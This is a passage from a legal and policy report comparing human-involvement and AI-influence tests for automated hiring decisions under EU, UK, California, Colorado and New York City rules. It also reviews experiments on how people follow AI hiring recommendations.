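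The treatment of temporary suspensions matters most for hiring. The regulator counted a suspension as a decision because the driver lost income immediately, even though Uber said that a person reviewed suspected fraud before any permanent deactivation. If the courts agree, an employer could not defend an automated rejection at the first stage by pointing to careful human work at later stages. A rejected applicant is in a worse position than a suspended driver because the applicant never reaches those stages.

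### "Meaningful human involvement" in the UK

The UK inherited Article 22 when it left the EU and has since replaced it. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision counts as solely automated if it had "no meaningful human involvement". The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox (2026) describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". An employer may now let software reject applicants by itself, provided the employer tells them about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply if the decision uses sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

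The Act does not define "meaningful", but it requires anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful to consider how far the decision was reached by profiling. Scoring applicants on their likely performance is profiling. The more the recruiter's choices depend on the scores, the harder it will be for the employer to show that her part was meaningful. Ministers can also, with Parliament's approval, make regulations that declare particular kinds of review meaningful or not.

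Another part of the same section sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence them. Suppose the recruiter could open any of the 460 low-scoring files with one click but never did. The weaker test would treat those rejections as involving a human because she had the opportunity to intervene. The test for employers would not, because it requires her to have been involved.

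In its recruitment report, the ICO asks whether a person can really affect the outcome before it takes effect, and has the "authority, discretion and competence" to change it. A person can have one of these qualities without the others. A recruiter may have formal authority to interview anyone on her list, but little discretion if her manager expects her to interview the AI's top 20. Another recruiter may have discretion but lack the competence to use it well because nobody has told her what the AI's score measures.

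On 31 March, the regulator, the ICO, published a draft of its detailed guidance on the new law, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), for consultation. The guidance will also inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. Employers should check for a final version before they rely on the draft. They should also not assume that common practice in their industry is good enough, because a draft impact assessment that the ICO (2026) issued in May mentions evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

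### California's three conditions

California's privacy regulator wrote a more detailed test into rules that apply to automated decisions from 1 January 2027. The rules cover hiring and other significant decisions, but only by businesses subject to the state's consumer privacy act, so many small employers are exempt. A covered business must notify people before it uses automated decision-making technology, explain its use on request and, with some exceptions, let them opt out.

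These duties apply only if the technology replaces human decision-making or "substantially" replaces it, which the rules define as using its output to make a decision without human involvement. For involvement to count, the human decision-maker must:

- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
- review and analyse the output, along with any other information that is relevant to making or changing the decision;
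- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

If any of these conditions is not met, the system is covered. A recruiter who understands the scores and can overrule them, but looks at nothing else, fails the second condition. A recruiter who studies every file but must interview the 20 people the AI recommends fails the third.

The list gives an employer more guidance than the word "solely" does, but much still depends on interpretation. The rules do not specify how long an analysis should take or how a business should prove that it happened. Knowing how to interpret a score could mean knowing that a higher number is better, or knowing what the score predicts and for whom it is often wrong. An employer that teaches its recruiter only the first is taking a risk, because she needs the second to use the score sensibly.

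### Applying the tests to the 500 applicants

Under all three tests, nobody took a real part in rejecting the 460 unopened applications, because nobody saw those applicants' scores or files before the employer turned them down. The person who chose the cut-off and the manager who made the final hire were not considering those applicants, though the employer might point to their involvement. The Dutch regulator's treatment of suspensions also suggests that an early step with serious effects can be a decision in its own right.

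The results for the 40 files that the recruiter read are less certain:

| Law | The 460 unopened files | The 40 files the recruiter read |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated, and unlawful unless an exception applies | Human if the recruiter could change the result and considered the relevant data |
| UK Act | Solely automated, but generally lawful with safeguards | Human if the recruiter had real influence, with heavy reliance on scores counting against the employer |
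| California's privacy rules | Covered, so the employer owes notice and the other duties | Outside the rules if the recruiter met all three conditions |

Suppose the recruiter sends forward exactly the 20 people the AI recommended. The match does not fail any of the tests, because she may have read each file and agreed. But the employer then lacks the easiest evidence of her influence, a case where she disagreed, and would need something else, such as notes on individual candidates or a record of overrides in earlier rounds. If she had replaced three of the 20, that would show that she could change the outcome, but it would be only weak evidence of how carefully she had read the other 37 files.

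None of the tests sets a minimum review time. Three minutes may be enough to check a short application against clear criteria, but probably not to assess a portfolio or a long written answer. A reviewer's speed is most damaging to the employer when it makes the claimed review impossible, for example if the system logged 20 rejections by her within a minute.

Oddly, the two groups of rejected applicants also end up with different rights. In the UK, the person ranked 41st can insist that someone review her case, because the AI rejected her without human involvement. The person ranked 40th, whom the recruiter rejected after three minutes, has no such right under these provisions if those minutes count as meaningful human involvement. She keeps her other rights, including protection against discrimination.

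### California's rule for discipline and dismissal

California enacted a separate statute, SB 947, on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. It covers the discipline and termination of existing employees but not hiring, so it would not help any of the 500 applicants. It is still a useful comparison because it distinguishes two degrees of reliance on a machine. According to the statute's text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), an employer "shall not rely solely" on an automated system for discipline or termination decisions. If it relies on one "primarily", it must have a person corroborate the decision.

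Suppose a warehouse's software recommends dismissing a worker for missing her targets. The employer cannot let the recommendation take effect by itself. If a manager relies primarily on it, someone must check it against the data behind it or other information, such as personnel files, supervisors' evaluations, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision. If the employer goes ahead, it must tell the worker in writing that it relied primarily on the system and that a human corroborated the output, and give her the name of someone to contact. She can also ask for a description of the data about her that the system used.

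The duty to corroborate is more specific than a general demand for meaningful involvement, because the reviewer has to find support for the output or abandon it. But the statute lets the reviewer use the same data that produced the output. If the warehouse's scanner failed to record half of the worker's parcels, she would still appear to miss her targets on a second reading. Only a reviewer who also talked to the worker's supervisor or looked at her other work would be likely to notice the error.

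The statute does not define "solely" or "primarily". Fisher Phillips' *California Set to Restrict AI Use in the Workplace* pointed out that a similar bill, which the governor vetoed in 2025, gave no clear guidance on where one ends and the other begins. The boundary between primary and lesser reliance may cause even more disputes, because an employer with lesser reliance has no duty to corroborate or give notice. An earlier version of SB 947 would have required notice whenever a system assisted in the decision, but legislators narrowed it.

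They also put the burden of proof on the employer. Once someone shows that the employer used a system to make the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. The drafting leaves some doubt because the clause that triggers this burden refers to "disciplinary or deactivation" decisions, while the rest of the statute refers to discipline and termination. The civil penalty is only $500 per violation, but courts can also order injunctions, punitive damages and legal fees.

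### When no mental process means no decision

An Australian case shows that a test of human involvement can also work against the person affected. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), Pintarich owed the tax office a large debt that included interest. An officer entered some details into a computer system, which generated a letter from a template. The letter said that the office would accept a lump sum of about A$839,000 and that this included interest. Pintarich paid it. The tax office later said that the letter was a mistake and that he still owed interest.

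Pintarich argued that the letter recorded a decision to release him from the rest, which the office could not simply take back. The Full Federal Court disagreed, two to one. The majority held that a decision normally requires someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it outwardly. The letter looked like it expressed a decision, but the officer had never concluded that the office should give up the interest, so there was no decision for Pintarich to rely on.

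Justice Duncan Kerr dissented. He argued that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static", because government departments already used automated systems to make decisions in bulk without any human mental process. He was also concerned that people arrange their affairs around what appears to be a decision, so it would be unfair to let the agency that sent it disown it because of what its officer was or was not thinking.

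*Pintarich* was about an official's statutory powers and does not govern hiring by a private company. Under the GDPR, the absence of a human triggers extra protection, whereas on the majority's reasoning in *Pintarich* it can mean that there is nothing to enforce or challenge. If a court applied that reasoning to the 460 applicants, it might find that nobody had decided anything about them, even though they had lost a chance at a job.

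Legislators can avoid this problem by assigning the machine's output to a person. Australia's Migration Act, for example, treats certain decisions by an approved computer program as the minister's own. This establishes who legally made the decision and gives the person affected something to challenge, without implying that the minister read the file. It is almost the reverse of a human-involvement test, because the minister is answerable for the decision regardless of her part in it.

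### The incentive to add a reviewer

All of these tests except the one in *Pintarich* give employers a reason to involve a person, because enough human involvement can exempt a decision from some or all of the rules. Lawmakers partly intend this. An employer that gives its recruiter time, training and real authority to avoid Article 22 has provided much of the protection the article is meant to secure.

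A cursory review can look much like a real one from outside. Reading the 460 unopened files would take the recruiter 23 hours, while clicking "reject" on each after five seconds would take about 38 minutes. Either way, the 460 rejections would carry the recruiter's name. The law treats the two reviews differently, but a rejected applicant would see the same email, and the regulator might never investigate. Even in the Uber case, the fine came six years after the first complaint reached the French regulator in 2020.

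The temptation varies with what the employer can avoid. It is strongest under the GDPR, where a solely automated rejection is unlawful unless an exception applies. In the UK, an employer can admit that its software rejected the 460 and offer them the safeguards, which may well cost less than a convincing review of every file. In California, an employer can avoid the privacy rules' notices and opt-outs by adding a qualified reviewer. Adding a person avoids less under SB 947, because an employer that relies primarily on a system must still provide corroboration and notice. That employer is tempted to understate how much it relied on the system.

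A human can pass a test of this kind without improving the decision. A recruiter who reads every file, understands the scores and often overrides them would satisfy California's three conditions, even if most of her overrides were wrong.

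## Testing whether the AI shaped the outcome

An AI-influence test applies when an AI system's output affected the outcome, even if a person made the final decision. An employer can't avoid such a test by adding a reviewer, because the output may have swayed the reviewer. New York City has enforced one since 2023, and Colorado's takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's highest court has interpreted Article 22 of the GDPR as also depending on how the output affected the outcome, although the article reads like a human-involvement test.

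### When a score is itself the decision

SCHUFA is a German agency that estimates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. After receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a lender refused a loan to a woman identified in court papers as OQ. She asked the agency what data it held about her and told it to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of its method but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions. When the regional data protection authority took no action against SCHUFA, OQ went to court, and the German judges referred the case to the Court of Justice.

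In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled, in case C-634/21, that calculating the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, perform or end a contract. The court read "decision" broadly, to cover any act that can significantly affect a person. It relied on the German court's finding that banks refused a loan in almost every case where the score was too low. It was also concerned that treating the score as only a preparatory step would leave a gap in protection. The agency would owe OQ no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not explain a calculation it had never seen.

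A human at the bank could therefore sign every refusal without changing the status of the score. The ruling does not ban credit scoring, since the exceptions in Article 22 still apply, and the court left the German judges to consider whether national law provided a valid exception. The court also did not say how much reliance counts as strong. Refusal in almost every case is enough, but a lender that departs from the score in a fifth of cases can't tell from the judgment whether its reliance qualifies.

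For the employer with 500 applications, the ruling matters more for the 40 people whose files the recruiter opened than for the 460 below the cut-off, whose rejections were solely automated anyway. If she follows the AI's recommendation in nearly every hiring round, a court could treat the scoring as the decision even though she spent three minutes on each file. The vendor might then owe applicants an explanation too, so its legal obligations would depend on how its customers use the scores, which it doesn't control.

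That extension to hiring is plausible but not certain. SCHUFA compiles scores on its own account and sells them to many lenders, whereas a recruitment vendor often processes applications on an employer's instructions, which leaves the employer responsible under the GDPR. That arrangement narrows the gap that worried the court but does not close it, because an employer that is legally responsible for a score may still be unable to explain it.

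### Colorado's definition of influence

Colorado's legislature passed a broad law on AI discrimination in 2024, then replaced it before it took effect. Byte Back (2026), a privacy-law blog, describes the replacement as a narrower framework centred on transparency and disclosure. The governor signed it on 14 May 2026. The new law covers technology that an organisation uses to "materially influence" a consequential decision, and the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) defines that phrase in two parts. Both must be true:

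- The output is a "non-de minimis factor" in the decision, meaning more than a trivial one.
- The output affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people, recommending one of them, or limiting the options.

The Act does not count incidental, trivial or clerical uses. It also excludes tools used solely to summarise, organise, translate or present information for human review in administrative work. Spreadsheets are exempt if they need human analysis and contain no machine learning. The Act does not cover advertising either, so an employer that uses AI to choose who sees a job advertisement can shape the pool of applicants without triggering the test.

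The definition covers much ordinary recruitment software. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, points out that a tool only has to help "make, guide or assist" a decision before the question of material influence arises. Unlike California's privacy rules, the Act has no minimum organisation size, and it applies to nonprofits.

A covered employer may still use the tool, but it must tell applicants about it beforehand and send further information to those it rejects. Rejected applicants can correct factual errors and ask for human review where that is commercially reasonable. These duties are much lighter than Article 22's prohibition, so it is easier to justify applying them to a wide range of tools.

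### Two ways to measure a small influence

The statute does not specify how small an influence must be to count as de minimis, but it lets the attorney general clarify the definition through rules. In August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two standards and invited comments on both.

Under Standard 1, a factor was de minimis only if its effect on the outcome was "trifling, trivial, or incidental". It did not become de minimis just because other factors mattered more. Under Standard 2, a factor was de minimis if it was not a "substantial factor", which could be the case if other, independent factors played a significantly larger role.

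The difference matters most in close contests. Suppose an employer marks candidates out of 100, with 90 marks for a work sample and 10 for an AI score. One candidate gets 71 for the work sample and 4 from the AI, and another gets 69 and 8. The second wins 77 to 75, although she would have lost on the work sample alone. The AI score affected the outcome, so it would count under Standard 1. Under Standard 2, the employer could argue that the work sample played a significantly larger role, so the score was de minimis and the law did not apply. If that argument succeeded, the loser would have no right to learn that the AI score had changed the result.

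The department chose Standard 2 for its revised draft of 6 October, which kept the comparison with factors that played a "significantly larger role". The US Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, welcomed the choice of Standard 2 in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026).

### The presumption, and how an employer rebuts it

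A regulator can rarely see why a recruiter chose one applicant over another. Colorado's rules therefore presume that certain AI outputs influenced the decision unless the employer proves otherwise.

Both August standards used the same presumption. It covered any output that set a threshold, limited the options, or produced a score, rank, recommendation or similar inference, if the output was about the person concerned and consistent with the outcome. The decision-maker also had to have reviewed the output, or someone had to have used it to screen what the decision-maker saw. According to *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, a bulletin from the law firm Fisher Phillips, this description fits most screening tools in applicant tracking systems and most résumé-ranking software.

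The attorney general adopted revised rules on 19 November. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a recruiting newsletter, quotes the adopted presumption as covering a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person that the employer reviewed "before or during the decision-making process". He does not mention consistency with the outcome as a condition. Instead, he lists a decision against the output as evidence that an employer can offer in its defence. If the adopted rules dropped this condition, an employer that overrode the AI now has to produce a record of the override, whereas the presumption would not have applied under the August draft.

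An employer can rebut the adopted presumption with evidence that the person who decided:

- carried out "an independent review or analysis of substantial information, other than the ADMT output" (ADMT is the Act's abbreviation for automated decision-making technology);
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so;
- had the authority to conduct their own review;
- had enough expertise in the subject;
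- made a decision that was inconsistent with the output.

Most of this list comes from Standard 2, but time was in neither August standard. Standard 1 also included evidence that the decision-maker had recorded a judgment before the output became available. This is useful to anyone designing a process, and it is unusually good evidence of independence because a score can't influence a judgment that someone has already written down.

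In a hiring example from the adopted rules, a manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and looks at each candidate's AI score. The rules still presume that the score had a material influence, because the manager saw it while deciding. The employer can probably rebut the presumption "so long as the hiring manager can provide evidence of the review". If the manager hires the first name on a ranked list without looking at anything else, the employer cannot rebut it. Staney quotes a later Fisher Phillips bulletin on the practical result: "Saying 'a human made the final call' is not, by itself, a rebuttal."

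The rebuttal makes Colorado's test more like California's three-part test than their opening definitions suggest. Both depend partly on whether a person with authority analysed other information. Colorado adds time and subject expertise, while California requires the reviewer to understand the AI's output. In practice, these details may matter less than the starting point, because an employer in Colorado that showed its recruiter a score is covered by the law unless it has evidence to rebut this.

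### Objections from business and from privacy groups

The Chamber argued that the October presumption confused correlation with causation. A trained reviewer who independently reached the AI's conclusion would still trigger it, so the rule "penalizes accuracy rather than measuring it". The Chamber also thought the rule would weaken the incentive to do human review, which the statute treats as a protection.

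The first point is sound, and the hiring example shows that agreement is weak evidence of influence. The AI recommends 20 of the 40 applicants. If the recruiter ignored it and chose 20 at random, she would pick about ten of the recommended applicants and leave out about ten of the others, so roughly half of her 40 decisions would match the AI's output by chance. A skilled recruiter would agree with a good system far more often, even if it had no influence on her.

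But a presumption only determines who has to produce the evidence, and the employer has the recruiter's notes, the system logs and access to the recruiter, while the applicant has only an email. Deleting the consistency condition without replacing it would also have widened the presumption to cover decisions that went against the AI. The Chamber proposed replacing the condition with the factors in the employer's defence, such as the reviewer's authority and independent analysis, which would have turned most of the rule into a test of human involvement.

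Other industry groups wanted something similar. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, complained that Colorado's threshold was "significantly lower" than California's. SIFMA (2026), which represents securities firms, asked the department to interpret "materially influence" to include a standard of human involvement.

The Chamber also asked the department to confirm that the law does not cover tools that apply fixed human criteria, such as "if-then" cut-offs. This is reasonable for a fixed eligibility question, such as whether an applicant has the right to work. It would be a serious loophole if it also exempted cut-offs applied to an AI score. The employer in the example could then say that the 460 applicants had failed a fixed rule by not being in the top 40, even though the AI's predictions about each applicant determined who was.

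Privacy advocates had the opposite worry, that organisations could use provisions in the proposed rules to evade their responsibilities. In July, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) supported the statute's definition of "materially influence" in joint comments to the department with the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay. By the October hearing, EPIC was calling the proposed rules a positive step, but its counsel, Kara Williams, testified that many of the draft rules would let organisations "continue to avoid responsibility".

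The rebuttal partly supports that concern. Every item on the list is about the reviewer's circumstances or work, and an employer can prepare documents about all of them in advance. A job description can state that recruiters have authority, and a calendar can show that they had two hours, but neither shows whether the score changed a particular recruiter's mind about a particular applicant. Such evidence is still useful, though more for ruling out independence than for proving it, because a recruiter without time or authority almost certainly did not decide independently.

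### Are the rules in force?

The statute takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to decisions made from that date. Staney reported on 3 December that the rules had been adopted but were not yet final, so an employer should check the attorney general's published text before relying on any summary.

Enforcement is a separate matter because xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the 2024 law, and the US government joined on its side. In April the company and the attorney general asked the court to pause the case while the state revised its legislation. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) granted the request and extended the pause to any replacement law passed in the same session, which includes the new Act.

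The order bars the attorney general from starting enforcement or an investigation over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. xAI has 28 days from the final adoption of the rules to make that request. If 19 November counts as final adoption, the deadline is 17 December.

Because the order is tied to the date of the violation, it does more than delay cases. If the court refuses the injunction on 1 March 2027, for example, the attorney general could act on violations from 16 March onwards, but a failure to notify an applicant in February would stay protected. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) gives the same interpretation. If the court grants the injunction, the protection could last much longer.

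The order leaves the statute and its starting date in place. Other laws still apply, so a rejected applicant who suspects discrimination can bring a claim under Colorado's anti-discrimination law. But the order leaves no one to enforce the Act's own duties for now, because the Colorado General Assembly gave that role only to the attorney general and created no new right for individuals to sue. Even after the order ends, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation before suing, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. That requirement expires in 2030.

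### The 500 applicants, with and without evidence

Suppose the employer with 500 applications is hiring in Colorado after the law takes effect. In the first version, the recruiter can see the scores as she reads the 40 files, and she sends forward exactly the 20 people the AI recommended. The manager also sees the scores, interviews the 20 and hires one. Neither the recruiter nor the manager keeps notes.

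The recruiter may have thought hard about every file, but the employer can't show it. The scores were about individual applicants and she reviewed them before deciding, so the presumption applies to the 20 people she rejected. It also applies to the manager's 19 rejections. The interviews must have given him plenty of other information, but the rule's example requires evidence of the review, and the employer has only his recollection.

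In the second version the decisions are the same, but the employer has better records. The recruiter wrote a line or two about each file before opening its score, and the system logged that order. Her notes refer to facts in the applications, and her written instructions let her choose anyone on the list. She has recruited for similar posts for years. The manager scored each interview against set questions and kept the sheets.

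| People rejected | Without evidence | With evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 460 below the AI's cut-off | Covered | Covered |
| 20 after the recruiter's reading | Covered, because the employer can't rebut the presumption | Probably not covered |
| 19 after the manager's interviews | Covered, unless the employer finds other evidence | Probably not covered |

"Probably" is needed because three minutes may be less than the time reasonably necessary. It might be enough for a two-page CV and a short list of criteria, but if applicants also submitted a portfolio, the log of her reading times would weaken the employer's case.

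The 460 are covered in both versions. The statute's definition applies to them directly, because their scores were the only factor in the rejections and determined the result. Their coverage doesn't depend on the presumption, which, as Staney quotes it, concerns outputs that the employer reviewed, and possibly nobody at the employer looked at their scores.

The extra evidence therefore changes the position of 39 of the 499 people who were turned down. Once the employer has set up notices for the other 460, it could include these 39 at very little extra cost. An employer that wanted to fall outside the law altogether would have to show independent review of all 500 files. If writing a useful note took one minute on top of the three minutes' reading, the review would take more than 33 hours. For a process like this, accepting that the law applies is much cheaper than proving that it doesn't.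 The calculation is different for an employer that receives 15 applications and reads them all anyway.

### New York City's self-applied threshold

New York City's Local Law 144 covers a tool that issues a score, classification or recommendation and "substantially assists or replaces" discretionary decision-making in hiring or promotion. Employers judge for themselves whether their tools have that much influence. If a tool is covered, the employer must have an independent auditor test it for bias by sex and by race or ethnicity within the year before using it, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates at least ten business days in advance.

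The city's rules narrow the threshold considerably. They cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions based on other factors, including a person's judgment. The law does not apply to an employer that says it gives the score and the recruiter's reading equal weight. In the example, the 460 rejections would be covered because the employer considered only the score. For the other 40 people, coverage depends on how much weight the recruiter gave the score, which only the recruiter knows.

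*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports on 155 student investigators who looked for the required documents as a job applicant would. They checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may have used no such tool, and others may have decided that theirs fell below the threshold, a conclusion the law does not require them to announce. The paper's title refers to the resulting problem that an outsider can't distinguish an exempt employer from one that ignores the law.

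Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 people involved in the new auditing business for *Auditing Work* (2024). They concluded that because definitions were unclear, auditors, vendors and employers had to work out the law's practical meaning among themselves, and did so in ways that failed to protect applicants.

The city did little to check compliance. In December 2025, New York's state comptroller published an audit of the city department responsible for enforcement. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two. When the auditors called the city's helpline to report problems with hiring tools, three-quarters of their calls never reached the right place. Applicants are also unlikely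 to complain about a tool if they don't know it scored them, and employers weren't publishing the notices that were supposed to inform them.

### What each kind of test misses

A human-involvement test can miss AI's influence on a conscientious reviewer. A recruiter may meet all three of California's conditions by reading the whole file, understanding the score and having full authority, and still rate an applicant lower because she saw a poor score. An AI-influence test can cover that decision, but it doesn't address the quality of the human's work when no AI is involved. A recruiter who rejects 460 people without using AI, after glancing at their names, owes them nothing under Colorado's law.

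Influence is also harder to establish. A system can log whether a recruiter opened a file, but whether a score affected her decision depends on what she would have decided without it, which nobody can observe in a single case. An employer could estimate the effect over many cases by randomly hiding the score in some of them, but that would not reveal which applicants would have fared differently. Colorado's law avoids this problem by presuming influence, so it will cover some decisions that the AI did not affect. That mistake leads to an unnecessary notice, whereas under a rule like Article 22 it could make a lawful process unlawful.

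To satisfy a human-involvement test honestly, an employer must pay staff to consider every case carefully, including the great majority that nobody will question. Under an influence test, it pays mainly for notices, records and reviews of the cases that people contest. The earlier calculation for the 460 suggests that reviewing only contested rejections can take less than half as long as reading every file. But applicants who never respond to the notice get no more attention than before, so most applicants get less under an influence test than they would under an honest human-involvement test.

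Employers can evade both the human-involvement test and the influence test. The simplest way around the first is a largely nominal review. To get around the second, an employer might replace each score with an AI-written summary and claim Colorado's exemption for tools that merely present information. A summary that opens with a two-year gap in employment can hurt an applicant as much as a low score, but it contains no number for an investigator to find. The exemption should not cover a summary that amounts to a recommendation, though someone would have to read the summaries to notice. An employer could also tell its recruiter to reject a few of the AI's choices in each round. Those overrides would be evidence only about those applicants, but they might make the whole process look independent.

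Colorado's presumption improves on New York's threshold, because an employer that showed its recruiter a score can't escape the law merely by stating how much weight she gave it. But the employer is still the first to judge whether its evidence is good enough, and if it decides that the law doesn't apply, it notifies nobody. The statute's duty to keep records for three years has the same weakness, since it applies only to organisations that use a covered tool. Someone outside would have to look for employers that wrongly exempted themselves. The legislature gave the attorney general $46,190 for the work in the 2026-27 financial year, assuming it would take two-fifths of one post.

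## What people do when an AI advises them

Researchers can estimate how much an AI's advice changes people's decisions by showing it to some people and hiding it from others. If they also know the right answers, they can tell whether the human reviewer improved the decisions. They need separate evidence of influence and improvement, because a recruiter who just copies a good system may still choose well.

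The most informative studies compare the person alone, the AI alone and the person with the AI. Researchers need the person-alone results to tell how far the advice moved people, and the AI-alone results to tell whether the human reviewer was worth adding. Most hiring studies lack at least one of these comparisons.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other available evidence shows it is wrong. In 1999 Linda Skitka and colleagues described an experiment in which people monitored a simulated flight with an imperfect automated aid. Some missed events that the aid failed to report, and some followed a wrong prompt even though reliable instruments contradicted it. Agreeing with a machine counts as automation bias only if the person has access to contrary evidence. One of the best-known hiring experiments deliberately provided no such evidence.

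### Copying a biased recommendation

Wilson, Sim and colleagues recruited 528 people online in the United States to screen résumés for 16 occupations (*No Thoughts Just AI*, 2025). In each round, a participant had four minutes to choose three of five male candidates for interview. Four candidates were qualified, and the researchers had picked their work histories because other raters scored them as about equally good. Two of the four were white, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth candidate was unqualified, so the researchers could discard rounds in which someone chose him.

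Each participant did one round without AI and three with simulated recommendations, which favoured neither group, one group moderately, or one group exclusively. For the moderate rounds, the researchers used the bias they had measured in three real language models, and also tested its reverse. Participants had to pick three people from two equal pairs, so every valid choice favoured one group. The table shows how often most of the chosen candidates were white, estimated from 1,526 rounds.

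| Whom the AI recommended | High-paid jobs | Low-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (no AI) | 49% | 41% |
| One white and one non-white candidate | 49% | 54% |
| Mostly white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Only white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Mostly non-white candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Only non-white candidates | 9% | 14% |

In the study reported in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), most participants went along with the AI even when it recommended only one group, which is about as obvious as bias can be. Even people who rated the recommendations as poor shifted towards them in some rounds. These results are bleaker than lead author Kyra Wilson's summary that "unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases."

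This is strong evidence that the recommendations influenced participants. Practice or tiredness could have affected comparisons with the round without AI, which always came first. But the neutral recommendations were randomly mixed in with the others and gave a similar baseline. Participants were not professional recruiters, and no real job was at stake. Having some hiring experience made no detectable difference.

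The qualified candidates in the experiment were equally good, and nothing in the résumés contradicted the AI's recommendation, so following it was a reasonable way to break a tie. The experiment therefore cannot show that following the AI made any single choice worse. The harm is in the pattern of choices, because a tie-break that keeps favouring the same group is discrimination. A recruiter with 40 similar files and 20 recommendations would face many such ties, and could read every file conscientiously and still pass on most of the AI's bias.

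Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, most of them at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. Only some of the AI systems were programmed to be fair. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2024) first reported that the professionals largely ignored the advice. EU Policy Lab (2025) later reported that they were equally likely to follow it whether or not the system was designed to be fair.

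Those statements are compatible, since people can ignore good and bad advice equally often. The fair system reduced gender bias, but the professionals' own biases still affected their decisions. Wilson's participants mostly copied the AI, while the European professionals mostly followed their own judgment, and neither group reliably filtered out the bias. The European experiment used simulated decisions, so it can't show how the same staff would act with a manager waiting for a shortlist.

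### Whether the reviewer improves on the AI

Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, measured accuracy as well as influence. He hired 181 professional recruiters to screen 44 applications each for a software job, judging only the candidates' mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey that tested people's maths, so he knew the right answers. He randomly assigned recruiters to get no AI, an AI that was right about 75% of the time, one right about 85% of the time, or a benchmark that gave the correct answer. He told them how accurate their system was and let them practise with feedback. The results below cover the last 32 applications and leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

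| Advice | AI alone | Recruiters with the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% right |
| Worse AI | 75% right | 75.4% right |
| Better AI | 85% right | 74.4% right |
| Correct answers | 100% right | 84.8% right |

Recruiters with the better AI did slightly better than those with none, though the difference could be due to chance. They did much worse than the AI alone, which would make six mistakes over 40 files, while recruiters who could overrule it would make about ten. Recruiters with the worse AI were about as accurate as their system. Recruiters who received the correct answers still rejected about 15% of them, although they had been told the AI was right more than 99% of the time.

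In Dell'Acqua's model, a reviewer weighs the effort of checking a case against the chance that the AI is wrong about it. With a more accurate AI, fewer cases are worth checking, and the AI's mistakes in the cases left unchecked go through. The model assumes that checking always reveals the right answer, so a better AI can make the combined result worse by discouraging checks. The time that recruiters spent fits this account. They took about 30 seconds per application with the worse AI, about 19 with the better AI and about 20 without AI.

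The accuracy figures fit this explanation less well. Unaided recruiters were wrong more than a quarter of the time, so checking a recommendation themselves was far from certain to give the right answer. Recruiters with the better AI were less accurate than the AI itself because they overruled too many of its correct recommendations. If they had stopped paying attention and approved everything, they would have been right 85% of the time.

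Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, quoted in Collins's *Human-AI collaboration* (2024), states the finding more strongly, saying that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none. The experiment found no disadvantage compared with having no AI. The gap between the better and worse AI was one percentage point, well within chance, though it was borderline significant on a ten-point measure that also counted recruiters' confidence.

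Recruiters who described themselves as experienced gained about 11 points from receiving the correct answers, while the others gained about 17. The experienced recruiters were more willing to depart from the AI's advice, which helped when the advice was mediocre but hurt when it was excellent. They accounted for most of the benefit of the worse AI.

The task was narrow, since the recruiters judged one measurable skill from a sparse application and never met the applicants. Software engineers built the algorithms for an experiment published in 2020, so current systems may be more or less accurate, but overruling a more accurate adviser still tends to make decisions less accurate.

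#### Managers who overruled a hiring test

Real managers have more information, because they interview applicants. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2015), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms that hired for simple service jobs, comparable to data entry or call-centre work. The firms had introduced an online test that labelled applicants green, yellow or red by predicted performance. Managers could see the labels but could still hire whomever they preferred.

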